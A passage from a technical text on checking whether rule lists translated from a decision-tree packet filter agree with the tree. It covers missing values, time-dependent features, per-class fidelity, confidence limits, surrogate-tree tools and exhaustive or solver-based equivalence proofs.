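| 100,000 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
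| 500,000 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.73 |

Leo's tree had to shrink from ten levels to three, and from four features to two, to make room for a million flows. Storing each feature in 16 bits instead of 32 also saved memory, so the switch could hold twice as many flows, but accuracy fell by 7% on average. With eight bits it could hold four times as many, and accuracy fell by 14%.

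### Missing values

Some packets lack a feature that the tree tests. When a network splits a large packet into fragments, only the first carries the port numbers, and a ping has none.

The original CART handles missing values with surrogate splits. Each node stores backup tests on other features that divide the training examples in nearly the same way as the main test. If an input lacks the main feature, the tree applies the best surrogate whose feature is present. If no surrogate's feature is present, the input goes to the side that received more training examples. scikit-learn has no surrogates, but in recent versions, training determines which way each split sends missing values.

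To keep the surrogates, the rules have to spell them out. Suppose the packet filter's surrogate for the port test is "length at most 900". The rule for leaf E then needs a companion:

```
port >= 1024, rate >= 6               -> drop
no port, length >= 901, rate >= 6     -> drop
```

Each of the other leaves also needs a second rule, which makes ten rules instead of five. The device must also be able to test whether a packet has a port. If every feature could be missing, a path with ten tests and one surrogate for each test could become 1,024 rules.

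Most translations leave out the surrogates, so rule lists that are equivalent on complete inputs can disagree when a field is missing. For example, a 200-byte fragment might arrive with no port from a source with a rate of 10. The tree with the surrogate accepts it at leaf A. The five leaf rules all test the port, so none matches and the device applies its own default. The compact list drops the fragment, since only rule D can match without a port and the rate is too high. A device that fills empty fields with 0 treats the fragment as traffic to a low port and accepts it.

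The conditions are therefore redundant only if every input has a value for every feature. Removing the port test from rule D makes it also match slow traffic that has no port. In KNIME's exported rules, a test on a missing value gives a missing result instead of true or false, so the program that runs the rules needs a way to handle that result.

### Features that depend on time

A flow's features are incomplete until the flow ends, but a filter has to decide earlier. *immUNITY* (2026), which runs a tree on a network card, waits for the third packet of a flow and sends shorter flows to separate rules. In *FSNIC*, O'Cuill, Li and colleagues (2026) collect statistics over eight packets for a small neural network. This raised the model's accuracy on one dataset from 86.92% with single packets to 97.68% in a simulation with recorded traffic. They chose eight as a simple starting point, and another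 number would give different feature values for the same flow.

Averages also depend on how the device divides. A device without a division operation can divide by eight by dropping the last three binary digits, which discards the remainder. Suppose a tree tests whether the average length of eight packets is at most 512.5 bytes, which means a total of at most 4,100. The device tests whether the rounded-down average is at most 512, which is also true for totals of 4,101 to 4,103. Comparing the total with 4,100 would avoid both the division and the error.

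The packet filter's rate has a similar problem, because "recently" could mean several things, and a rule with the same text can give different results depending on which meaning is used. Suppose the rate in the training data is always the number of connections in the previous ten seconds, while the device resets its count every ten seconds. A source opens five connections to high ports just before a reset and five just after it. In the training data, its rate climbs to 10, and the tree drops the later connections. The device never counts more than five, so it accepts all ten.

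The device's own decisions can also change the rate. *Rethinking IPv6 Defense* (Aljoby, Alzayani and colleagues, 2026) uses hand-written rules that limit how many packets a source may send in a given time. The paper's device drops a packet if the count has reached the limit, and adds to the count only if it lets the packet through. Suppose the packet filter counts connections the same way, and a source tries 50 connections to high ports and then sends a long packet to port 80. In traffic recorded without a filter, the source's rate is above 50, and the tree drops the packet at leaf C. But the device has counted only the five connections it accepted, so it lets the packet in at leaf B.

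Aljoby and colleagues also keep approximate counts to save memory, and several sources may share a counter. A quiet source can then appear busy because of traffic from the others. The packet filter could therefore block a legitimate customer whose true rate is 2.

They ran the same program on a software switch and on a network card. Over 15 attack scenarios, the average F1 score was 94.26% on the software switch and 99.60% on the card. They attribute the gap to irregular timing in the software, which matters most near the end of a time window or close to a limit. Timing can't easily explain the whole gap, because the software switch missed the most attacks, almost 17%, in a scenario with forged internal addresses, and the check for those doesn't use a time window.

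Learned rules show similar differences in Suricata, a standard detection system. *IDSForge* (2026) reports F1 scores 0.69 to 2.11 percentage points lower in live operation than offline, mainly because Suricata computes flow features packet by packet.

The best protection is to compute the training features exactly as the device will. Parvez and colleagues changed the program that extracts their training data to output its statistics at the end of each group of packets and then reset them, as the switch does. During operation, the groups must also match those used in training. The switch uses the flow size in a packet header to determine where each group ends, so an attacker who forges that number can shift the boundaries and change the values that the tree tests.

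## Measuring fidelity

Since fidelity is a share of inputs, a score depends on which inputs the test includes. Let μ be the distribution of those inputs, for example the flows that reach one firewall in a month. The fidelity of rules R to a tree T is

F = P(R(x) = T(x)), where x comes from μ.

Anyone who has the tree can estimate this by running it and the rules on the same flows and counting the matching decisions.

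Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, defines fidelity the same way for models that output probabilities and measures disagreement as the average squared difference between two outputs. If the outputs are decisions coded 0 and 1, this average equals the disagreement rate, 1 − F.

If the inputs are divided into separate regions, the overall disagreement rate is the average of the regions' rates, weighted by each region's share of the inputs. A region with few inputs therefore barely affects the total. In one of Burger's experiments, simple models imitated a neural network in the neighbourhoods of 50 chosen points. The average squared disagreement was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 close to the point, which is the part the simple model was supposed to explain. Only about 4% of the test inputs were that close.

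### Two directions of error

The packet filter's rules can depart from the tree by dropping a flow that the tree accepts or by accepting one that it drops. The two faults from earlier sections are pure cases of each. Moving the drop rule to the top of the list blocks 900 flows that the tree accepts, and deleting the port test from rule B lets in 250 flows that it drops. Per-class fidelity keeps these directions apart:

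| Fault | All 10,000 flows | 9,500 flows the tree accepts | 500 flows the tree drops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop rule moved to the top | 91% | 90.5% | 100% |
| Port test deleted | 97.5% | 100% | 50% |

Overall fidelity is 0.95 times the fidelity on accepted flows plus 0.05 times the fidelity on dropped flows. Deleting the port test therefore lowers overall fidelity by only 2.5 points, although it disables half of the filter's blocking.

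For security, the list that scores 97.5% may well be worse than the one that scores 91%. An attacker needs only one way in, and nobody complains when an attack gets through. An operator would probably notice the moved drop rule within a day, because customers complain when they can't connect. But blocking 900 legitimate flows could do real damage at a hospital, and some of the 250 wrongly accepted flows may be harmless. If each type of error does the same harm every time it occurs, the deleted port test is the worse fault whenever a wrongly accepted flow does more than 3.6 times as much harm as a wrongly dropped one.

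*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, credits Moradi and Samwald with calculating fidelity per class for imbalanced data. They group the inputs by either the true label or the model's own prediction. Grouping by the tree's decisions suits a translation better, because it directly measures what share of the tree's blocked flows the rules also block. Grouping by true label mixes in the tree's own mistakes, so a harmful flow that both the tree and the rules accept raises the fidelity on harmful traffic.

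The same review mentions that a single rule's fidelity can be measured by its precision, which here means the share of the flows it matches on which the tree makes the same decision. The drop rule "rate at least 6" matches 1,400 flows, and the tree drops 500 of them, so its precision is 36%. In an ordered list, though, only the flows that a rule decides should count. At the bottom of the compact list, the drop rule decides only those 500 flows, so its precision is 100%. Calculating precision this way for each rule at its position in the list would have identified the moved rule, which the overall score of 91% doesn't do.

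### What a filter with one answer scores

A fidelity score means little unless the reader also knows the score of a filter that treats every flow the same. A filter that accepts everything blocks no flows, yet it agrees with the tree on 95% of them, more than the list with the moved drop rule does.

Burger builds this comparison into a measure called Target-Model Skill:

skill = 1 − (disagreement of the rules) / (disagreement of a reference).

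The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for rules no better than the reference. If the reference is "accept everything", it disagrees with the tree 5% of the time. The rules with the port test deleted then score 1 − 2.5/5 = 0.5, and the rules with the drop rule moved score 1 − 9/5 = −0.8.

Cohen's kappa is 0.66 for the deleted port test, 0.49 for the moved drop rule and 0 for accepting everything. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which looks for simple rules that reproduce large neural networks for tables, requires a kappa of at least 0.8, so both lists would fail. Both measures correct for class imbalance, but they don't show the direction of the errors, and they still rank the list that lets in 250 flows above the one that blocks 900.

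Rule sets whose rules all give the same answer occur in practice. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, studied rules that decide which users may do what with which documents. In their main example, the policy grants only 5.5% of the 600,000 possible requests. They generated candidate rules from a sample of labelled requests and kept the 300 that matched the most requests, all of which denied access.

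This rule set has an F1 score of 0.971 for denials and 0 for permissions. The average is 0.486, but a rule set that permits everything would get the same average under a policy that grants about 94% of requests, so the average alone doesn't show which failure has occurred. A rule set that denies everything is also easy to mistake for a cautious one.

Keeping more rules didn't stop the rule list from giving the same decision for every request. Candidate rules for the common decision matched so many more requests that they filled every place in the ranking. Ranking by number of matches had this result in all 12 combinations of four policies and limits of 100, 300 and 1,000 rules. Ranking by the share of correct decisions had the same result, because many rules tied at 100% and the number of matches broke the ties. The problem never occurred when Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati ranked the rules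 for each decision separately and took rules from each ranking in turn.

The leaves of a tree carry the same risk. The packet filter's three largest leaves are A, B and D, and all accept. If an operator keeps only these leaves and sets the default to accept, the filter accepts everything.

Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati also compared the rules with a learned classifier on the requests the rules covered. The table gives error rates against the true policy, so these rates measure accuracy, but the same arithmetic applies to fidelity.

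| Decision maker | Legitimate requests refused | Forbidden requests permitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules that deny everything | 100% | 0% |
| Learned classifier | 5.8% | 30.3% |

Four of the five rule-selection methods tested looked better than the classifier on one kind of error and worse on the other. A researcher who reported only the right-hand column would recommend the rules.

### What a test without disagreements proves

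Suppose the rules and the tree agree on all n test flows. The true disagreement rate p could still be above zero, since the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent flows is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

C4.5's error estimate for a rule without mistakes uses the same formula with 25% in place of 5%. *Missing data as data* attributes the approximation 3/n, known as the rule of three, to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. In medicine, it gives an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, such as one age group. For a filter, the important subgroup is the traffic that the tree drops.

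| Flows tested, with no disagreement | Number | 95% upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All flows | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| Flows the tree drops | 500 | 0.6% |
| Flows in leaf C | 100 | 3% |

So even if the rules match the tree on all 10,000 flows, they could still let through up to 0.6% of what the tree would drop. If the tree would drop a million flows a day, the rules could let through up to 6,000 of them. A single disagreement among the 500 flows would raise the limit to just under 1%.

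Someone who wants more than 95% confidence can change the 0.05, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends for small medical studies. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n, or 0.9% for 500 flows.

Lowering the 95% limit for dropped flows to 0.1% requires 3,000 dropped flows. The tree drops one flow in 20, so about 60,000 flows must be recorded. Recording takes most of the effort, because the tree itself can pick out the flows it drops.

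A test on random requests can easily miss rare faults. A rule that wrongly refuses 400 of 600,000 possible requests passes a test on 1,000 random requests about half the time. This is consistent with the rule of three, by which passing the test means only that the error rate is probably below 0.3%, and here it is 0.07%. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati also checked deny rules that a person and three language models had written from a plain-English description of a policy. They tested every possible request instead of a sample, which took less than a second.

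### Flows that are not independent

The formula assumes that flows are independent, but flows in network traffic seldom are. A port scan can produce hundreds of flows that differ only in the port number. If the rules handle one of them correctly, they will usually handle the rest correctly too, so the rest add little evidence.

Suppose the 500 dropped flows come from 20 sources with 25 flows each, and the flows from each source are so similar that the rules get either all or none of them right. The test then has only 20 independent observations, and the upper limit rises from 0.6% to about 14%. Errors within a source are usually only partly correlated. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of flows by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of flows per source and r is the correlation between errors within a source. With m = 25 and r = 0.5, the 500 flows count as about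 38 independent flows, and the limit is roughly 8%.

Removing duplicates helps only a little. *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) describes a detector tested on a public dataset after its developers removed exact duplicates. They point out that near-duplicates remain, and that flows from the same period or the same staged attack are still related. Their random forest did very well on the dataset but raised almost no alerts on attacks in their own laboratory.

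A better test groups the data by source, day or attack and counts each group as one observation. This gives a wider limit that better reflects the uncertainty.

### Which inputs to test

Replaying last month's traffic shows how many decisions would have been different. It gives much less information about rare traffic, and almost none about an attacker who adapts. With the port test missing from rule B, sources with rates from 6 to 20 can reach high ports. They account for only 2.5% of the recorded flows, but an attacker who discovers the gap can send everything through it, and the rules will be wrong about all of those flows. Confidence limits computed from recorded traffic don't cover this case, because the attacker has changed μ.

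An obvious alternative is to choose inputs uniformly at random from all possible values. This treats every input alike, including the ones that an attacker might choose. But it works badly for the packet filter. If port, length and rate are all 16-bit numbers, nearly all random inputs have a high port, a long packet and an enormous rate, and the tree drops 99.98% of them. Both faulty lists then look almost perfect:

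| Test inputs | Fidelity with the drop rule moved | Fidelity with the port test deleted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded flows | 91% | 97.5% |
| Uniform random inputs | 99.99% | 99.98% |
| 16 inputs next to the thresholds | 69% | 75% |

Testing on uniformly random inputs even reverses the two lists' ranking by fidelity. Per-class fidelity is again more informative. The list with the moved drop rule agrees with the tree on only 42% of the few random inputs that the tree accepts.

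The last row of the table comes from testing the values on either side of each threshold. For the filter, these are ports 1023 and 1024, lengths 512 and 513, and rates 5, 6, 20 and 21, which make 16 combinations. Moving the drop rule causes wrong decisions on five of them, and deleting the port test causes wrong decisions on four. The resulting percentages are worthless as estimates because they depend on how many values the tester picks, but a test like this finds faults with very little effort.

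Testing at the thresholds also finds faults that random inputs can miss. Rounding halves to the nearest even number changed the filter's port threshold from 1023.5 to 1024 and its rate threshold from 5.5 to 6. The rounded rules and the tree disagree on five of the 16 test inputs. A sample of 10,000 uniform inputs would contain no such disagreement about 86% of the time. Tests should cover the thresholds of the rules as well as those of the tree, because a rewritten rule may have a threshold where the tree has none.

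Perturbed inputs are real flows with slightly changed features, so they fall between recorded and invented traffic. The tester compares the classifier's decisions on these flows with those of the rules. If a flow to port 8080 has a rate of 5, raising the rate by one exposes the missing port test. The tester doesn't need to know the classifier's thresholds, so the method also works for a neural network, which has no thresholds to list.

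However, many of the changed inputs may be impossible. Burger added random noise to records from a US census dataset with five numerical features, including working hours and capital gains. About 73% of the noisy records broke a physical constraint, such as a ban on negative gains or a limit of 168 hours in a week. Preserving the correlations between the features made no difference. The reason is probably that most people have no capital gains or losses, so symmetric noise makes at least one of the two negative about three-quarters of the time.

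A disagreement about a packet with a negative length is harmless, because no such packet can arrive. Testers should therefore remove impossible inputs but keep unusual ones, because an attacker can send any packet the network will carry.

All these tests can run on a table of feature values, which is fast but doesn't check how the device calculates them. Testing the device at a rate of 6 requires opening six real connections.

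### Surrogate trees

Operators who want rules from a neural network or a random forest can train a surrogate tree, which learns to imitate the model's decisions instead of the true labels, and then translate that tree into rules. This makes two translations. If the rules R disagree with the original model M on some input, then the tree T must disagree with M on it or the rules must disagree with T. Over the same inputs, therefore,

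P(R ≠ M) ≤ P(T ≠ M) + P(R ≠ T).

When there are only two possible decisions, an input that both translations change gets its original decision back, so the total disagreement may be lower than the sum of the two translations' disagreements. Suppose the packet filter's tree imitated a neural network and disagreed with it on 1% of the flows. With the port test missing, the rules would disagree with the network on between 1.5% and 3.5% of the flows. If the rules translated the tree exactly, the disagreement would stay at 1%.

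That 1% could still matter a great deal, because it is 100 of the 10,000 flows. If the network drops 500 flows and the tree accepts 100 of those, the tree misses a fifth of what the network blocks, even before it is translated into rules.

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, present a program called Trustee that extracts surrogate trees from any model. With the settings they suggest as a starting point, it works like this:

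1. Label the training data with the model's decisions.
2. Draw a random sample of 30%, train a CART tree on part of it, and test the tree on the rest.
3. Add the inputs that the tree got wrong to the training data again, with the model's decisions as labels, so that later samples contain more of them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 50 trees, and keep the one with the highest fidelity.
5. Prune that tree to the ten branches that classify the most inputs.
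6. Run steps 2 to 5 ten times, and output the tree that agrees most with the other nine on average.

The last step guards against a tree whose structure depends on one chance sample. Fidelity alone wouldn't reveal this, since two trees can imitate a model equally well with quite different rules. Burger similarly found that changes in sampling altered the explanations without a comparable change in their disagreement with the model.

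Trustee's fidelity was 0.99 or 1.00 on seven published models. For classifiers, this is the tree's F1 score, calculated with the model's decisions in place of the true labels, so it isn't comparable with the percentage of decisions that match. For example, the packet filter's list without the port test agrees with the tree on 97.5% of the flows, but its F1 score is only 0.67 with drop as the positive class.

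Pruning reduces these scores. Kitsune is an anomaly detector made of neural networks. Because it outputs a number, Jacobs and colleagues measured fidelity as R², the share of the variation in Kitsune's output that the tree reproduces. R² fell from 0.99 for the full tree to 0.94 for a tree pruned to its top three branches. Ranking branches by size also favours the common class, as it does for the packet filter's leaves.

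Their data also shows that average fidelity is a poor measure of fidelity on a rare attack. A tree extracted from a random forest for 13 kinds of attack had 899 nodes and a fidelity of 0.99. The test data had up to 680,000 flows per attack, but only three of Heartbleed, which steals data from a server's memory. Even if the tree and the forest agreed on all three, the 95% upper confidence limit for their disagreement rate on Heartbleed would be 63%.

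A tree that matches its model perfectly on test data may stop matching it after a small change in the inputs. Jacobs and colleagues extracted a tree with just three tests from a neural network that recognises VPN traffic. It matched the network on every test input. They then changed the three bytes that the tree tests in every VPN sample, so that the tree's logic would misclassify them. The network's F1 score against the true labels stayed at 0.955, because the network could use other bytes that the tree did not test.

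High fidelity doesn't make up for a bad model either. For a different detector, Trustee produced a tree with a fidelity of 0.99. When Jacobs and colleagues ran the detector on traffic from a university campus, it recognised none of 1,344 denial-of-service flows. A tree that matched the detector on that traffic would have missed them too.

### Genos and rules from normal traffic

Many anomaly detectors learn only from benign traffic and raise an alert when a flow differs too much from it. Extracting a tree from such a detector is difficult because a CART tree needs examples of both classes to place its thresholds, and the detector's training data contains hardly any examples that it would reject.

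*Genos* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by exploring the space around the benign data. The program first splits the data with a tree, using the detector's anomaly scores instead of class labels. In each leaf, it draws the smallest box that contains the flows the detector classifies as normal. It then tests invented inputs just outside each side of the box, moves towards inputs that score as less normal, and sets the rule's bound where the detector starts to report an anomaly. The rules accept inputs inside the bounds, and a default rule treats all others as attacks.

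Li and colleagues measured fidelity on four kinds of detector and two datasets, and report 97.79% overall, with some scores above 99.9%. Agreement on perturbed flows ranged from 98.9% to 100%. They call this agreement robustness, though the word more often means that a model's decision stays the same when its input changes slightly. Their measure allows the detector's decision to change, as long as the rules' decision still matches it.

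The rules were compact, with fewer than 30 for each detector on one of the datasets. Genos had higher fidelity than Trustee and two other methods for extracting trees, but all of them had access only to benign data. This is a fair test of a tool for anomaly detectors, but it puts Trustee at a disadvantage because Trustee needs examples of both of the model's decisions. Splitting the flows randomly into training and test data could also have put near-duplicates in both.

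### IDSForge and its comparison table

*IDSForge*, from October 2026, uses its rules as the detector, so they don't have to reproduce a source model. A neural network learns to draw a box around each benign flow and its neighbourhood, and a compiler turns the boxes into Suricata rules that let matching flows pass. A default rule raises an alert for everything else.

The researchers compared it with four methods that explain an existing model, in this case an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct benign flows and reports an anomaly when the reconstruction is poor. LIME and LEMNA normally explain single decisions, so the researchers had to combine many explanations into one classifier. SCD-Tree and Trustee produce rules for the whole model. Fidelity here is the share of test flows on which the explanation and the model make the same decision. The last two columns compare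 each method's decisions with the true labels on the CIC-IDS2017 dataset.

| Method | Fidelity, CIC-IDS2017 | Fidelity, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Fidelity, TON-IoT | Attacks detected | Benign flows accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 15.89% | 15.17% | 13.42% | 78.89% | 0.14% |
| LEMNA | 16.94% | 16.06% | 14.21% | 81.24% | 0.86% |
| Trustee | 50.71% | 59.56% | 46.85% | 99.81% | 38.44% |
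| SCD-Tree | 94.75% | 93.01% | 92.83% | 99.37% | 93.60% |
| IDSForge | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.64% | 99.66% |

IDSForge's fidelity is 100% by definition, not by measurement, because the model is its own rule set and so agrees with itself on every input. A rule set that blocks everything would also score 100%. The researchers say the same, and that the meaningful comparison is in the detection rates. IDSForge does very well on those, although they still compare a new detector with imitations of an older one.

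The other fidelity scores depend on the choice of the autoencoder as the source model. Trustee scored 0.99 or more in its developers' own tests and about 0.5 here. The two sets of tests used different models and fidelity measures, and in this comparison Trustee had only benign flows to learn from. Its low score is good evidence against using it in that situation, but not against using it on a random forest with labelled attacks.

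About 80% of the flows in CIC-IDS2017 are benign, so a rule set that accepts every flow would probably have agreed with the autoencoder far more often than Trustee's tree did. LIME's fidelity was 16%, and reversing every one of its decisions would have raised it to 84%. This suggests that the combined classifier was a poor use of LIME's explanations.

The rules made some decisions differently in Suricata, even though their fidelity is 100% by definition. On replayed test traffic from three datasets, their F1 scores were 0.69 to 2.11 percentage points lower in Suricata than offline.

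The loss in F1 doesn't show how many decisions changed. Suppose 500 flows are harmful, and the offline rules and the device each detect 480 of them without false alarms. Both have an F1 score of 0.98, but they disagree on as many as 40 flows if none of the 20 that each misses are the same. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* requires input-by-input agreement because a rule can match a model's accuracy while being right about different examples. For IDSForge, that would mean recording Suricata's decision on each replayed flow and comparing it with the offline rules' decision, separately for the flows the offline rules accept and the flows they reject.

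## Proving that rules and tree agree

Testing on recorded traffic can lower the upper limit on the disagreement rate, but bringing it to zero requires a complete check. Such a check is possible because trees and rules only compare features with thresholds, so a small number of inputs can represent all the others. For larger filters, a solver can search the whole input space without trying inputs one by one.

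### Twelve tests for every possible input

The packet filter's tree has one threshold for the port, one for the length and two for the rate. They split the ports into two ranges, the lengths into two and the rates into three, which makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 cells. The compact list (A, B, D and a default of drop) has the same thresholds, so any two inputs from the same cell pass and fail the same tests in both the tree and the list. Testing one input per cell is therefore enough to check whether the two agree on every input.

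The table uses ports 80 and 8080, lengths 200 and 1,000, and rates 3, 10 and 30. Bold marks a decision that differs from the tree's.

| Port | Length | Rate | Tree | Compact list | Drop rule moved to the top | Port test deleted from B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 200 | 3 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| 80 | 200 | 10 | accept | accept | **drop** | accept |
| 80 | 200 | 30 | accept | accept | **drop** | accept |
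| 80 | 1,000 | 3 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| 80 | 1,000 | 10 | accept | accept | **drop** | accept |
| 80 | 1,000 | 30 | drop | drop | drop | drop |
| 8080 | 200 | 3 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| 8080 | 200 | 10 | drop | drop | drop | **accept** |
| 8080 | 200 | 30 | drop | drop | drop | drop |
| 8080 | 1,000 | 3 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| 8080 | 1,000 | 10 | drop | drop | drop | **accept** |
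| 8080 | 1,000 | 30 | drop | drop | drop | drop |

The compact list matches the tree in all 12 cells, which proves it is exact. If all three features are 16-bit numbers, these 12 tests cover about 280 trillion possible inputs. Moving the drop rule changes the list's output in three cells, and deleting the port test changes it in two.

*Formal analysis of firewall policies* (Marmorstein, 2008) applies a similar idea to whole networks. The method sorts hosts into classes that the firewall treats alike, so a tester can cover every case with a few hosts from each class.

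### Rounding adds cells

The 12 tests in the table are enough to prove agreement only if the rules use no thresholds that the tree lacks. For example, rounding halves to the nearest even number changes the port threshold to 1024 and the lower rate threshold to 6. The rounded rules still pass, because none of the tests uses port 1024 or a rate of 6.

The cells have to come from the thresholds of the tree and the rules together. Port 1024 and rate 6 then become ranges of their own, which gives 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 cells. The rounded rules are wrong in seven of them, and in all seven they accept traffic that the tree drops:

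- three cells with port 1024, short packets and rates of 6, 7 to 20, and 21 or more
- two cells with port 1024, long packets and rates of 6 and 7 to 20
- two cells with higher ports and a rate of exactly 6, one for each range of lengths

If feature i has kᵢ different thresholds, the number of cells is

(k₁ + 1) × (k₂ + 1) × … × (k_d + 1).

Ten features with nine thresholds each divide the input space into ten billion cells, which a program can check in about three hours at a million cells per second. Twenty such features make 10²⁰ cells, which would take the same program about three million years, although a tree with that many thresholds may have fewer than 200 leaves.

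### Asking a solver for a disagreement

A satisfiability solver, which can find redundant conditions, can also compare a large tree with a rule list. The questions go leaf by leaf. Let β be the conditions that define a leaf's box, and let C₁ to Cₙ be the conditions of the rules in order. Under first match, rule i decides an input exactly when

Cᵢ ∧ not C₁ ∧ … ∧ not Cᵢ₋₁.

For a leaf that drops, the solver searches for an input that satisfies β but that an accept rule decides. For a leaf that accepts, it searches for an input that satisfies β but that a drop rule or the default drops. Any input it finds is a counterexample, which a person can confirm by running it through both the tree and the list. If the solver shows that no leaf has such an input, the list matches the tree exactly, because every possible input belongs to some leaf.

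We can answer all five questions by hand for the compact list. Leaf A's box lies inside rule A, leaf B's inside rule B and leaf D's inside rule D, so the list accepts everything in those three leaves. No accept rule matches anything in leaf C, because its length contradicts rule A and its rate contradicts rules B and D. None matches anything in leaf E either, because its port contradicts rules A and B and its rate contradicts rule D.

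If rule B lacks its port test, the question for leaf E has an answer, such as port 1024, length 40 and rate 6. This counterexample also helps locate the error, because rule B accepts the input. Marmorstein uses counterexamples and the history of the rules to automate part of the repair. A program can find further disagreements by excluding the cell that contains the first answer and repeating the question.

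In an accept list with a default of drop, wrongly accepted traffic is much easier to find than wrongly dropped traffic. To find wrongly accepted traffic, a program compares each drop leaf with each accept rule. A leaf and a rule share an input unless some feature has no value that both allow, so the program needs at most leaves × rules × features comparisons. To find wrongly dropped traffic, the program has to search each accept leaf for inputs that no rule matches, because several rules may cover the leaf together even if none covers it alone.

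If a filter drops by default, it is easy to prove that its rules don't accept anything the tree blocks, but it can be much harder to prove that they don't block anything the tree accepts. The reverse is true for a list of drop rules with a default of accept, which is another reason to prefer a default of drop.

### Why gaps are hard to find

Deciding whether a tree and a rule list agree on every input is coNP-complete. This means that if they disagree, an input on which they differ is a short proof that anyone can check quickly. It also means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem whose "no" answers have short proofs that are quick to check.

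The second part follows from a problem about formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF). Such a formula joins several terms with "or", and each term joins true-or-false variables or their negations with "and". For example,

(x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (not x₁) ∨ (not x₂)

is true whatever the values of x₁ and x₂. Deciding whether a DNF formula is always true is a well-known coNP-complete problem. To turn it into a question about filters, write one accept rule for each term, add a default of drop, and compare the list with a tree that consists of a single accept leaf. The two agree on every input exactly when the formula is always true. A fast general method for comparing rules with trees would therefore also solve the problem for formulas. The tree in this argument has only one leaf, so the difficulty comes entirely from the overlapping rules.

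No algorithm solves a coNP-complete problem in polynomial time unless P = NP. This limit applies to the worst case, and an ordinary filter may take far less time to check. It also doesn't imply that the worst-case time must grow exponentially.

Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, found the same contrast for nine other questions about classifiers with true-or-false features, such as how many inputs belong to a given class. All nine have polynomial-time methods for decision trees, but none has one for DNF formulas or decision lists unless P = NP. To count the inputs in a class, a program can add up those in each of the tree's leaves for that class, but with a list it would have to avoid counting the overlaps between rules twice.

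Elmallah and Gouda, in *Hardness of Firewall Analysis*, prove that 13 problems about firewalls are NP-hard. They start from 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true-or-false variables satisfies every clause of a formula, where each clause joins three variables or negations with "or". They turn each clause into an accept rule that matches exactly the assignments that violate it. The clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", for instance, becomes

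```
x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x3 = 0   -> accept
```

The last rule discards everything else. A packet reaches that rule only if it satisfies all the clauses, so even deciding whether this firewall discards any packet is as hard as 3-SAT.

Elmallah and Gouda then turn to other problems, including whether a firewall matches every packet, whether a rule is redundant and whether two firewalls are equivalent. Their last step is to show that anyone who could compare two firewalls quickly could also find redundant rules quickly, by comparing the firewall with and without each rule. Removing every redundant rule from a long list is therefore also hard.

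These constructions need a separate field for every variable. If the number of features is fixed, the problem becomes tractable in theory, because n thresholds per feature make at most (n + 1)^d cells for d features, which is polynomial in n. Elmallah and Gouda cite algorithms for several of their problems that take on the order of n^(e+1) steps for n rules and e integer fields. But for 2,000 rules and five fields, that is 6.4 × 10¹⁹ steps, or about 2,000 years at a billion steps per second. Complete checks are practical only because most filters need far fewer steps than this limit.

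### Comparing trees or disjoint rules

Comparing two trees is easy, even with many features. A program checks whether the box of each leaf in one tree overlaps the box of any leaf in the other that has a different class. Two boxes overlap if their ranges overlap on every feature, and each overlap is a disagreement region. For two trees with 1,000 leaves each and ten features, the check takes at most ten million range comparisons.

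Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, prove that deciding whether two trees are equivalent takes only polynomial time. They were responding to a method by McTavish and colleagues that finds a shortest DNF formula for each tree and compares the formulas. That method takes exponential time and memory on some trees. It can also report a difference between two equivalent trees, because a tree may have several shortest formulas and the program may not always pick the same one. In experiments on trees that trigger the method's worst case, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's algorithms were orders of magnitude faster.

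An operator who retrains a tree can compare the leaves of the old and new trees to see whether the decisions have changed and for which traffic, even if the new tree looks completely different.

Comparing a tree with rules that don't overlap is almost as easy as comparing two trees. Checking each rule against each leaf finds any conflicts, and counting the inputs covered reveals any gaps. If a leaf's box contains 100 inputs, and two disjoint rules cover 60 and 30 of them, the remaining ten must go to the default. With overlapping rules, this sum could count some inputs twice. An operator who keeps one rule per leaf can therefore check every edit with little computation, but has to give up the shorter list that overlapping rules allow.

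### Listing every disagreement region

A yes-or-no answer is enough for a list that is supposed to be exact. If somebody has deliberately shortened the rules, the operator needs to know where they differ from the tree and how much it matters. Decision diagrams can provide a complete list of differences. University of Texas System's *System and method of resolving discrepancies between diverse firewall designs*, a patent, uses them to compare two or more designs for the same firewall, and the tree and its rules can serve as two such designs. The comparison has three steps:

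1. Build a decision diagram for each design.
2. Split edges and copy nodes until both diagrams have the same shape and the same labels, without changing any decision.
3. Compare the decisions at the ends of matching paths. If they differ, the conditions on the path describe a disagreement region.

Merging neighbouring cells gives these regions for the packet filter's three faults:

| Fault | Region | Tree | Rules | Recorded flows |
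| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop rule moved | port ≤ 1023, length ≤ 512, rate ≥ 6 | accept | drop | 600 |
| Drop rule moved | port ≤ 1023, length ≥ 513, rate 6 to 20 | accept | drop | 300 |
| Port test deleted | port ≥ 1024, rate 6 to 20 | drop | accept | 250 |
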